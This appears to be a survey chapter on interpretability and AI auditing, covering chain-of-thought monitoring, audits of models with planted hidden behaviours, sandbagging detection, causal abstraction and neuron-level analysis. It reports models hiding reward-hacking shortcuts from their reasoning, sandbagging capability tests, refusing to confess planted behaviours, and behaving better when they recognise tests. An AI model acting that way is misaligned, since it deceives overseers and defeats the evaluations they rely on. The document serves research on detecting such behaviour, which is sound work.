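Rudin's evidence is strongest for inputs that are meaningful on their own, such as age and blood pressure. A single pixel means almost nothing, so a graph of risk against its brightness would not help. To handle images, Rudin's group built networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training pictures, and reported accuracy close to that of ordinary networks. People can see which parts the network matched, but the measure of similarity still comes from an opaque calculation.

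The gap is much wider for language. Nobody has produced a model with readable terms that can translate a letter or write a program as well as a large language model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys attempts to train networks that are easier to interpret, for example by making most of their weights zero. Such a network may be easier for a specialist to study, but a doctor could not check it as easily as a graph of risk against age. Rudin's advice is therefore sound for a court or hospital with a table of records, but it gives little help to someone who has to use a language model.

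### Does a model's written reasoning explain its answer?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike LIME and SHAP scores, this text comes before the decision and can help produce it. Each word the model writes becomes part of its input for the next, so in a long multiplication it may use the intermediate results it has written. But the network also does a great deal of computation between words, and none of it has to appear in the text. For instance, a model can use a hint in the prompt without mentioning it.

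Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes what happened when training put pressure on the model's reasoning. Google measured how often the model took shortcuts, and how often it mentioned them, in a small training run separate from any production model. A shortcut means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, such as by writing a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers.

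According to a report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in a model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who monitored only the reasoning text might have concluded that the model was becoming more honest.

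If those signs fairly measure how many shortcuts the model took, it took 126 at the end of training for every 100 at the start. The number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning text during training, such mentions stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

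Even without such pressure, the reasoning would be incomplete, since the model already left out one shortcut in nine at the start. At the end it still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so reading the reasoning would have caught many of them. A shortcut mentioned in the reasoning is therefore useful evidence, but the lack of any mention is much weaker evidence that the model took none.

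How weak this evidence is depends partly on how well the model can control what it writes in its chain of thought. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, can do this better than any current model. Nobody knew that when Google released it, because CoTControl, the benchmark that measures this ability, did not yet exist.

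## Does looking inside a language model help auditors?

An audit is a search for hidden or unwanted behaviour in a model. Outside auditors usually have only black-box access, so they ask the model questions and study its answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that this is not enough for a rigorous audit. Researchers have since tested part of their argument by planting a behaviour in a model and measuring whether auditors find it more often when they can look inside the model.

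### The case for white-box access

Casper and colleagues start from the point that no finite number of questions can guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions, as Moore's theorem suggests. Auditors have to guess which questions matter, and a developer who knows the questions can correct the answers to them while leaving the underlying fault in place. Auditors also can't tell whether the model gave a harmless answer itself or a separate filter blocked a harmful one.

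An auditor with white-box access can train the model a little further, which sometimes brings back harmful abilities that the developer thought training had removed. The auditor can also use the weights to calculate which change to an input would do most to make the model fail, instead of searching by trial and error.

Reading a model's activations might also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model tailors its answers to each user's politics. Questioning the model can turn up examples, but finding none is weak evidence that it doesn't do this. Casper and colleagues reason that the evidence would be stronger if no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal.

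This works only if the classifier would have found the information had it been there. Linear probes for black and white discs, for example, did badly on Othello-GPT even though the network was tracking the board. Also, if a model can follow a conversation, its activations will usually contain what users have said about themselves, whether or not it panders to them. So auditors will rarely get such a clean negative result.

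*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit needs at least black-box access. Querying a system gives direct evidence of how it behaves, works on any design, and carries less risk of the model being leaked. The paper leaves open when auditors need more, so its position is compatible with Casper's argument. To limit leaks, Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work on the developer's premises, as nuclear inspectors do, or use an interface that runs their tools without letting them copy the weights. They also want auditors to see training data and internal test results, which they call "outside-the-box" access.

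### Tools for reading and changing activations

Probes can detect only properties that someone has thought to look for, so auditors who don't yet know what is wrong need tools that can suggest what to look for.

The logit lens is one of the simplest tools for looking inside a language model. The model's last step turns its final activations into a prediction of the next word. The logit lens applies that step to activations from an earlier layer, which gives a list of the words that already score highest at that layer. A secret word may be on the list even if the model never writes it.

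A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers or another language model label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. An auditor might then see that features labelled "government regulation" and "criticism" were active while the model answered a question about something else.

Steering changes a model's activations instead of just reading them. To steer a model towards honesty, researchers record its activations on honest and dishonest statements, subtract the dishonest average from the honest one, and add the difference to the model's activations as it answers. If the honest average were (2, 5) and the dishonest average (4, 1), the difference would be (−2, 4), and adding it to activations of (3, 3) would give (1, 7). Real models have thousands of these numbers at each layer.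 The auditor then compares the model's answers with and without the addition.

More recent tools describe activations in words. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained copies of language models to answer questions about another model's activations, which are supplied as part of the prompt. The training used about a million examples with known answers, such as whether a film review was positive or which words came just before the ones that produced the activations. An auditor can then ask questions that were not in the training, such as what information the model is withholding.

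A natural-language autoencoder is trained without known answers. One copy of the model writes a description of some activations, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original. The autoencoders in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations. But a description can help with reconstruction and still contain false statements.

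### Models that keep a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. Another answered questions as if it knew the user's sex, and a third followed coded instructions in its prompt. A smaller language model acted as the auditor and had to guess the secret.

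Tools that looked inside the model consistently helped the auditor, but techniques that used only text helped more. The best was prefilling, where the auditor writes the opening words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is", and the model continues from there. Prefilling counts as black-box because it doesn't require access to the model's activations, but users of an ordinary chatbot can't do it, so outside auditors may need the developer's cooperation even for black-box work.

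Activation oracles then narrowed the gap. On the secret-word models, the oracle gave the right word only 21% of the time, but the best earlier inside tool did so just 4% of the time. On the coded instructions, the oracle was right 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the earlier tool. It also matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three kinds of secret. Karvonen and colleagues had trained it only on activations from the original models, before they were taught secrets, so it had learned something fairly general about reading activations.

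The auditors in these tests also had a lot of help, because they knew there was a secret and what kind it was. A real auditor might not know whether anything is wrong.

### An investigator with thirteen sets of tools

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the task more open-ended. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy, giving only positive feedback to people who worked at the AI company Anthropic, and flattering everybody. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All were also trained not to confess when asked, using one of two methods, one more effective than the other.

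The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the suspect model and usually had one extra tool. It ended each run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. Each of the 13 set-ups had 16 attempts at every suspect model, which made 896 runs per set-up.

| What the investigator had besides chat | Successful runs |
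|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues plain text outside the usual chat format. None of the three best tools uses the model's activations.

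Whether the inside tools helped depended on how the model had been trained. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the investigator succeeded in 40.2% of runs with chat alone and in an average of 46.9% with the five inside tools. On models that had learned from conversations and had the same weaker training, it succeeded about 34% of the time either way. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the inside tools lowered its success rate by an average of three to four percentage points.

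Those gains and losses almost exactly cancel when averaged over all 56 models. But honesty steering accounts for most of the losses, and the other four inside tools average about three points higher than chat. Activation oracles and another kind of steering did best, while the logit lens and sparse autoencoders added little.

Text completion, the best black-box tool, succeeded in 58.0% of runs overall, but much of its lead came from the way the researchers had planted the behaviours. On the models trained on documents, it succeeded in 86.6% of runs with the weaker training against confessing and 82.6% with the stronger. Given the overall average, it must have succeeded in only about 31% of runs on the models trained on conversations. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour will tend to produce similar text when asked to continue a document. On the hardest group of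 models, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

The results also depend on only 14 behaviours, one of which was scepticism about proposed laws to regulate AI. In the group where the inside tools did best, the investigator found this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with activation oracles. This raised the oracles' score for the whole group by almost six points. But the investigator also found it in 15 runs with two of the black-box tools, so it did not need to see inside the model. None of the inside tools helped to find the favouritism towards Anthropic's staff. The investigator found that by having the model write users' messages, because the imaginary users kept mentioning that they worked at Anthropic.

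### Why useful evidence often didn't help

Some tools produced good evidence that the investigator failed to use. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and traced it to several causes.

The investigator never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could prefill replies, it often supplied words the model would probably have written anyway. A helper model that automatically tried many different prompts fixed these problems, which is why the same three techniques scored much better with a helper.

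A tool could also distract the investigator from a good line of questioning. Across the four models with an excessive concern for animal welfare, the investigator identified the behaviour in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone. When it also had Petri's summaries, it succeeded in only 37, because it spent its time on the suspicions they raised and asked the models fewer questions. Honesty steering was more harmful, since steered models often confessed to faults they did not have.

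Even relevant evidence didn't always lead the investigator to the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that contained the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder picked out a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was close to the truth. But the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for cheating.

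A more capable investigator might have made the connection. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model by the standards of late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as investigators improve. The benchmark therefore measures how much a tool helped one investigator, which may be less than it could help a better one.

### Finding models that underperform on purpose

Developers decide what safeguards a model needs partly by testing whether it can do dangerous things. If a model hid its abilities in those tests, which researchers call sandbagging, it could be released with too few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of whether people could detect sandbagging. At the UK's AI Security Institute, one team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests, and the other three were harmless but had odd habits that might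 look suspicious. A second team had to identify which models were sandbagging.

After 160 hours of work with conversations, prompts and probes, the second team had classified one of the five models correctly. It had missed one of the two sandbaggers and labeled all three harmless models as sandbaggers. It then had another 80 hours, during which it could also train the models, and classified two correctly. Without any testing, labeling all five as sandbaggers would also have scored two, and labeling all five as harmless would have scored three.

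The probes, which had been trained to detect deception, did better than the black-box methods. They correctly flagged one sandbagger on many different tests, but they also flagged harmless models, some of which used a lot of double negatives. The team couldn't reliably tell true warnings from false ones, so it didn't know how far to trust the probes.

Training was the most useful method. After training on a single correct example of how to do a test, every sandbagging model performed at its full ability. Some harmless models also improved, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models this way to remove possible sandbagging before measuring their abilities, whether or not anyone has detected it. This supports Casper's argument for white-box access, since the auditors had to change the weights, although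 they didn't have to understand them.

The game involved only one team of auditors and ten models, including those in a practice round. The sandbagging models all followed fairly simple rules for when to underperform. A model that worked out for itself when to underperform might respond differently to training, or its written reasoning might reveal the sandbagging.

### Training models to describe themselves

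Another method that changes a model without explaining it has since done better than either chat or the activation tools. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in hundreds of models. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of additional weights, that made any of these models describe its own behaviour. Finally, they added the adapter to models it had not been trained on.

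In one comparison, an AuditBench investigator succeeded in 59% of runs with the adapter, 53% with the next best tool and 44% with the best tool that looks inside the model. The adapter's lead over black-box tools may be smaller, because Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for text completion. The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models.

When Shenoy and colleagues tried the adapter on Taylor's two sandbaggers, 33.0% of the answers described some kind of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for similar models that did not sandbag. An auditor could notice this difference by asking many times, but would have to know how often a harmless model of the same kind gives such answers. The adapter also failed to describe the specific ways these two models underperformed.

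In another test, the model had learned dozens of odd habits to get high scores from an automated grader. With the adapter, it described 16 of 52 habits, up from 2, but it never mentioned the grader. An auditor relying on these answers would have learned about some of the habits but not what caused them.

These methods are still improving. *WaXup* (November 2026) describes a way to train such self-reports by combining models that have different planted behaviours. On smaller AuditBench models, the new method's results kept improving throughout training, while the earlier method's peaked early.

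### Does it matter how researchers plant a behaviour?

In all these tests, researchers planted the behaviours by training a finished model further on one narrow subject. Such training can leave obvious traces in the activations, which would make tools for looking inside the model seem better than they are.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted the same harmless quirks in language models using several training methods. One quirk was a tendency to mention submarines whenever the subject was military. They adjusted the training so that, for any one quirk, nearly all the models showed it about equally often. Tools that examine a model's internals still detected the quirk much more easily after some training methods than others. Quirks were often harder to detect when the researchers mixed them into the model's original training, which is closer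 to how an accidental fault would arise. They were much harder to detect in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers. No training method consistently made quirks the easiest to detect across the different quirks, tools and types of model.

*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that planting a behavior can also make tools that look inside a model seem worse than they are. It compared two models that each gave false advice about baking cakes in 71% of relevant answers. One could still hold an ordinary conversation, but training had damaged the other, which kept repeating itself. The logit lens picked up words related to the false advice more often in the undamaged model. Across 19 of Szablewski's models, the lens tended to work better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge.

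The researchers then planted biases in medical models, such as a tendency to recommend low doses for Asian patients, and had an automated auditor investigate 163 of them. Tools for looking inside the models helped the auditor find the racial bias, but steering made it worse at finding a bias towards aggressive treatment of young patients. The auditor did best without these inside tools when the models mentioned the bias in their written reasoning. The value of seeing inside therefore depends on the fault, even when researchers plant similar faults in the same base model.

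Szablewski's models had only about a billion weights, and the relationships Wang and colleagues found are correlations. Even with these limits, a ranking of tools on one set of planted behaviours is weak evidence about which tool will work best on a fault that nobody planted.

### Explaining mistakes that nobody planted

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) avoided the problem by studying odd behaviour that arose naturally. Its program, CHIVE, gives a model thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and has a second model look for surprising answers. An automated investigator then edits the prompts in various ways to find out what caused those answers.

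In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing a function called randomNum, with inputs named max and min. The function multiplies a random fraction by the first input, rounds down and adds the second. With inputs of 10 and 2, it gives whole numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 answers, Gemma gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9. When the investigator renamed the inputs a and b and changed nothing else, only 1 of 30 answers was wrong.

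This is an intervention from outside, like overriding the thermostat in the furnace example. It shows that the names caused the error, but not how the network computed it. Such an investigation costs about two dollars.

Karvonen and colleagues used the results of many such experiments to test three tools for looking inside a language model: activation oracles, natural-language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders. A predictor, usually the language model Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, then estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurred. Sometimes it could consult one of the tools up to five times.

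None of the tools improved its predictions. Across 1,294 proposed edits for Gemma, the changes in a standard measure of accuracy, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, ranged from −0.012 to +0.004 depending on the tool and its settings, and none was distinguishable from zero. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B, and with predictors from OpenAI and Google.

The outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever linked them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the descriptions from natural-language autoencoders explicitly named the cause in only 0.6% of cases. This may be why the same tools did better on planted behaviours. A secret word stands out because it is active inside the model but absent from the conversation. The names max and min were already in the conversation, so finding them in the activations doesn't show that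 they caused the mistake.

Karvonen and colleagues let the predictor read the activations but not change them, because otherwise a high score would have shown only that experiments work. A predictor that could edit the prompt would simply run the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict, and changing the activations would come close to doing the same.

But the rule also excludes editing the activations, the most convincing method used on Othello-GPT. The CHIVE result is evidence against three ways of reading activations, but it doesn't test steering or other interventions. Nobody knows how well any read-only tool could do on this test, since some effects may be impossible to predict without trying them. Better tools might also find the missing information in the activations, or researchers might have to trace the calculation through the weights.

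### Clues from real audits

Anthropic has used natural-language autoencoders to audit its own models before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one case, according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the autoencoders' descriptions of the model's activations kept referring to Russian before the model reached the word "vodka" in the prompt. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the model from answering in Russian. The descriptions led the researchers to search the training data, where they found questions translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language.

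The training data confirmed the clue from the tool, but Karvonen and colleagues doubt that the tool was necessary. They described this behaviour and three others from the same work to older versions of Claude, without giving the causes, and asked for five guesses. The cause that the tool had suggested was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The descriptions came from people who already knew the answers, which may have made guessing easier. If the result holds more widely, auditors need tools for identifying the right explanation more than tools for suggesting new ones.

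Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a model whose dozens of strange habits, including putting chocolate in every recipe, came from one hidden motive. Automated auditors without access to the training data identified the motive in 12–15% of attempts when they had natural-language autoencoders, and in less than 3% with other tools. The autoencoders raised the success rate at least fourfold, but most attempts still failed.

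The tool's descriptions also include made-up details. One quoted a phrase about a white jacket that was nowhere in the text. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur across many descriptions and try to confirm them by other methods. A false statement about the model's reasoning is harder to check than an invented quotation, which can easily be compared with the conversation.

This matters most for questions that auditors can't settle by editing a prompt, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. The descriptions indicated such a suspicion on 26% of the problems in a popular programming test and in less than 1% of real conversations. Because nobody can observe the suspicion directly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check only that the figure moved in the expected direction, and it fell when they made the tests more realistic. In a survey published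 in November 2026, Barez and colleagues still considered it unclear whether current methods of looking inside are good enough for the serious failures that behavioural tests miss.

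## How detailed must an account of the inside be?

An investigator can know every part of a system and record everything the parts do, yet still not understand how the system works. Jonas and Kording (2017) demonstrated this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They used methods that neuroscientists use on brains to study a chip that engineers understand completely, then compared their findings with what engineers already knew.

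### A microprocessor studied like a brain

The chip was the MOS 6502, which powered the Apple I and, in an almost identical version, an Atari games console. Enthusiasts had photographed it under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) were connected, and written a simulator that gives the voltage on every wire, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second. Jonas and Kording used the simulator to start up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

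First they removed one transistor at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to part of a brain. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 each mattered to only one or two games. The transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use, so it would be a mistake to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors", and the results for these three games would probably not carry over to a fourth.

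Jonas and Kording also compared how often each transistor switched on with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors tracked the brightness closely, including five that they knew had no direct part in setting it. Another method tested whether past activity in one region of the chip helped predict activity in another. The results correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but for Pitfall they did not show the accumulator's effect on the registers. A third method summarised the activity of all the transistors as six patterns. Some of these matched real signals, such as the chip's clock, but knowing that a chip has a clock explains little about how it computes.

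An engineering student learns that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two stored numbers. The circuit that adds them is built from one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, each containing a few transistors. None of the methods recovered this hierarchy.

Brains differ from processors, and Jonas and Kording used fairly standard versions of the methods. They also thought that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation, such as addition. But someone would need to suspect that the chip adds before designing that experiment.

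### Three levels of explanation

Jonas and Kording describe what was missing using three levels of analysis, which they credit to the neuroscientists David Marr and Tomaso Poggio. The computational level is the problem a system solves. The algorithmic level is the procedure it follows and how it represents information, and the implementation level is the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. In addition, for example, the problem is to find the sum of two numbers. One procedure is to write them in columns and carry digits, and another is to count on from the first number. A person with a pencil or a computer chip could carry out either procedure.

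The level of detail needed depends on the question. Suppose the score in a game rises to 255 and then drops to 0. This happens because the program stores the score in a single byte, which can only hold whole numbers from 0 to 255. Knowing only that the program adds up points wouldn't explain the drop, and a record of every voltage would include the drop without making the reason obvious. The same thing would happen on a chip built from different components. But if the score went wrong only when the chip was hot, an engineer would have to look at the components.

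### Swapping a value inside a network

The owner of a neural network has its weights and so knows its full implementation, but researchers usually want to know the algorithm. They can guess one. Because many algorithms give the same answers, they also need a way to check whether the network uses the one they guessed.

The theory of causal abstraction provides a test. A simpler description of a system is faithful if changing one of its variables has the same effect as changing the matching part of the system. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c, each from 0 to 9. The hypothesis is that the network first works out a + b, holds the result at a particular place in its activations, and then adds c. The test goes as follows:

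1. Run the network on (4, 5, 6) and copy the activations at that place. If the hypothesis is right, they stand for 9.
2. Run it on (1, 2, 3), but replace the activations at the same place with the copied ones.
3. Let the network finish. It should now answer 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.

An answer of 12 supports the hypothesis but doesn't establish it, because each number in the first input is 3 more than its counterpart in the second, and replacing any two raises the total by 6. A second swap, with activations copied from (4, 6, 9), distinguishes between the possible pairs.

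| What the network holds at that place | Answer after copying from (4, 5, 6) | Answer after copying from (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that it uses | 6 | 6 |
| a alone | 9 | 9 |
| a + b | 12 | 13 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| b + c | 12 | 16 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 19 |

Geiger and colleagues therefore require the prediction to hold for every pair of inputs, here a million pairs. For larger problems, researchers test a sample of swaps and report how often the prediction was right. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) did this with GPT-2 small, an early language model, after it had been trained to add three numbers. The paper compared several accounts of what the model had added by each layer, and showed that an account can be only partly faithful.

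The general condition, as Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write it, is

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

L is the detailed system, H is the simpler description, and i is a change to L's internals. The function ω gives the matching change to H, and τ translates a state of L into a state of H. Making the change i in L and translating the result with τ should give the same state as making the change ω(i) in H.

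A swap also tests whether the network uses the information, which a probe alone can't do. In 2021 Geiger and colleagues used swaps to study two networks on a difficult task, deciding whether one sentence, such as "every baker eats no bread", follows from another. A network based on the language model BERT got 88% right, and an older type of network got 46%. Swaps showed that the BERT network partly followed the logical steps the researchers had proposed. The researchers found no such structure in the older network.

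### When the translation does the work

Passing the test may mean nothing if researchers can match activations to variables using any mathematical relationship, however complicated. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with no limit on that relationship and under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs it. The main assumptions are that each layer's activations still determine the input exactly and that, for any given output, each layer has some setting that would produce it.

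Suppose, for example, that the adding network actually computes b + c first, but its activations contain enough information to recover all three inputs. A sufficiently complicated mapping could recover a and b, add them itself, and then set the activations to whatever values make the network give the answer the hypothesis requires. Every swap would succeed, even though the network never computes a + b.

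Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They used sentences such as one where Ann and Bob meet and Bob gives something to someone, so the next word should be "Ann". Language models with random weights can't do this task, but the researchers used a flexible mapping to match such models to an algorithm for it, and the algorithm correctly predicted the result of every swap.

One response is to allow only simple mappings, such as linear ones. In the same experiments, linear mappings came close to a perfect match only after a model was fully trained. But networks may represent some things in ways that no linear mapping can capture, and simple mappings can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports linear mappings that linked causally unrelated features to imitate the hypothesized variable. With a somewhat more flexible mapping, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared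 to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

Another response is to test the match on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, because it relies on perfect knowledge of the network and doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the mapping from limited data. Geiger, Harding and Icard likewise argue that generalisation and prediction are the best way to decide which mappings to allow. But testing on new inputs helps only if they differ enough from the ones used to fit the mapping. The random language models passed on held-out sentences, but these were of the same kind as the sentences used for fitting.

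Researchers can also fit the same kind of mapping to a network with random weights, much as Adebayo used random weights to test saliency maps. If the mapping fits that network just as well, the match is not evidence about what the trained network learned.

### Full understanding or useful tools?

Researchers disagree about how much of a network to explain. The most ambitious aim is to read the whole network like a computer program, with a description of each part that holds in every context. Leo Gao of OpenAI defended this aim in December 2025, arguing that models can behave alike for different reasons and that knowing the reason helps predict what a model will do in a new situation. With a full account, researchers could therefore answer questions that nobody thought to ask when testing the model.

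Researchers are a long way from such an account. Even a perfect list of a network's parts might not be enough, because the connections between them can mislead. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) examines this problem in a model with a single layer. The problem arises because a network has to pass many signals through limited space. A large weight may connect two parts that are never active together, so the connection does nothing useful, but someone reading the weights like a program would mistake it for an instruction.

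In the same month as Gao, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) why they had given up full reverse engineering as their main goal. They now choose tasks that matter for safety and have measurable results, try simple methods first, and use complicated ones only where needed. Their leading example is an audit of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misbehaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They could therefore show that the 0% was misleading without needing to know how the model recognised tests, although the rate in ordinary use could be different.

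Nanda's team had learned the value of such tasks from its own work on sparse autoencoders in 2024. It had judged the autoencoders mainly by how accurately they could rebuild activations from a few features, without knowing how much accuracy was enough. It had also predicted that classifiers built on these readable features would work better on unfamiliar data. The team tested this prediction and found it mostly false.

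By this standard, AuditBench is evidence against tools that look inside the model, since the best black-box tool did better than any of them. But a tool chosen because it worked on present models may fail on the next one, like anything fitted to past results. If a later model represented its suspicion of being tested differently, subtracting the old direction might do nothing, and a score of 0% would again look more reassuring than it should. Critics also object that people who made major discoveries could rarely have said in advance what their discoveries would be good for. Newton could not have justified studying mechanics by listing its uses. Nanda and colleagues accept that more ambitious work could still succeed and don't think everyone should stop doing it.

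The pragmatic approach has since spread. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, Anthropic's interpretability team reported that it had moved away from trying to explain models completely. It now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

### Starting from behaviour

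Friedman and Duede argue that researchers should begin with behaviour and use it to interpret what they find inside. They draw on a 2017 paper in which the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues made the same argument about the brain. The microprocessor study offers some support. Its experiments were hard to interpret, partly because the games used so much of the chip at once.

Their example is the difference between believing something and merely accepting it, which means treating it as a good enough basis for action. A climber might refuse to trust an old rope on a cliff, yet bet a small sum that it would hold. The climber accepts that the rope is unsafe without believing it. An observer could distinguish the two states by changing the stakes, because belief, unlike acceptance, should depend only on the evidence. A probe that separates true statements from false ones can't make this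 distinction, since both states could produce the same label. The probe might also be detecting something that usually accompanies truth, such as what experts widely believe.

Friedman and Duede would still use tools that examine a system's internals, but only alongside demanding tests of its behaviour in many settings. Even these tests can be insufficient. Moore proved that two systems can behave identically in every test and differently afterwards, and in practice this can happen when a model recognises that it is being tested. Lindsey adds that models' written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

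Researchers need to check an internal signal against outside evidence before relying on it. Anthropic's researchers, for example, checked that signs of suspicion became rarer in more realistic tests. Once checked, a signal may be useful in cases where the model's behaviour reveals nothing.

### Are single neurons readable after all?

All three approaches would benefit if the parts of a network were easier to understand. Researchers originally studied individual neurons, the units in a network's layers, but many seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image classifier, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, which means that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Superposition was a main reason for building sparse autoencoders, which are meant to separate the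 concepts.

Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread the evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape common to both. In language models, a neuron that detects one thing often seems to start detecting related things during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to also detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think them unrelated.

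In a preliminary estimate, Cammarata finds that about 90% of neurons in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could explain only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. The new figures depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included, and Cammarata calls the whole argument a working hypothesis.

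A companion study by Cammarata's company, Goodfire, tested whether descriptions of neurons can predict what they do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a short description of a neuron and asked whether the neuron would respond to a given passage. The model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, which is a fairly easy comparison because random text seldom resembles the neuron's subject.

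Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer, though it can still serve unrelated purposes at different times. One neuron added the word "John" both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. That neuron has a simple effect on the output, even though it would be hard to describe what activates it.

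The findings reduce the work needed for the first step of reverse engineering, because researchers may be able to study the network's own parts instead of training a second network to find better ones. They also give the pragmatists another tool. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that selected neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours and could steer a model about as well as trained methods. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

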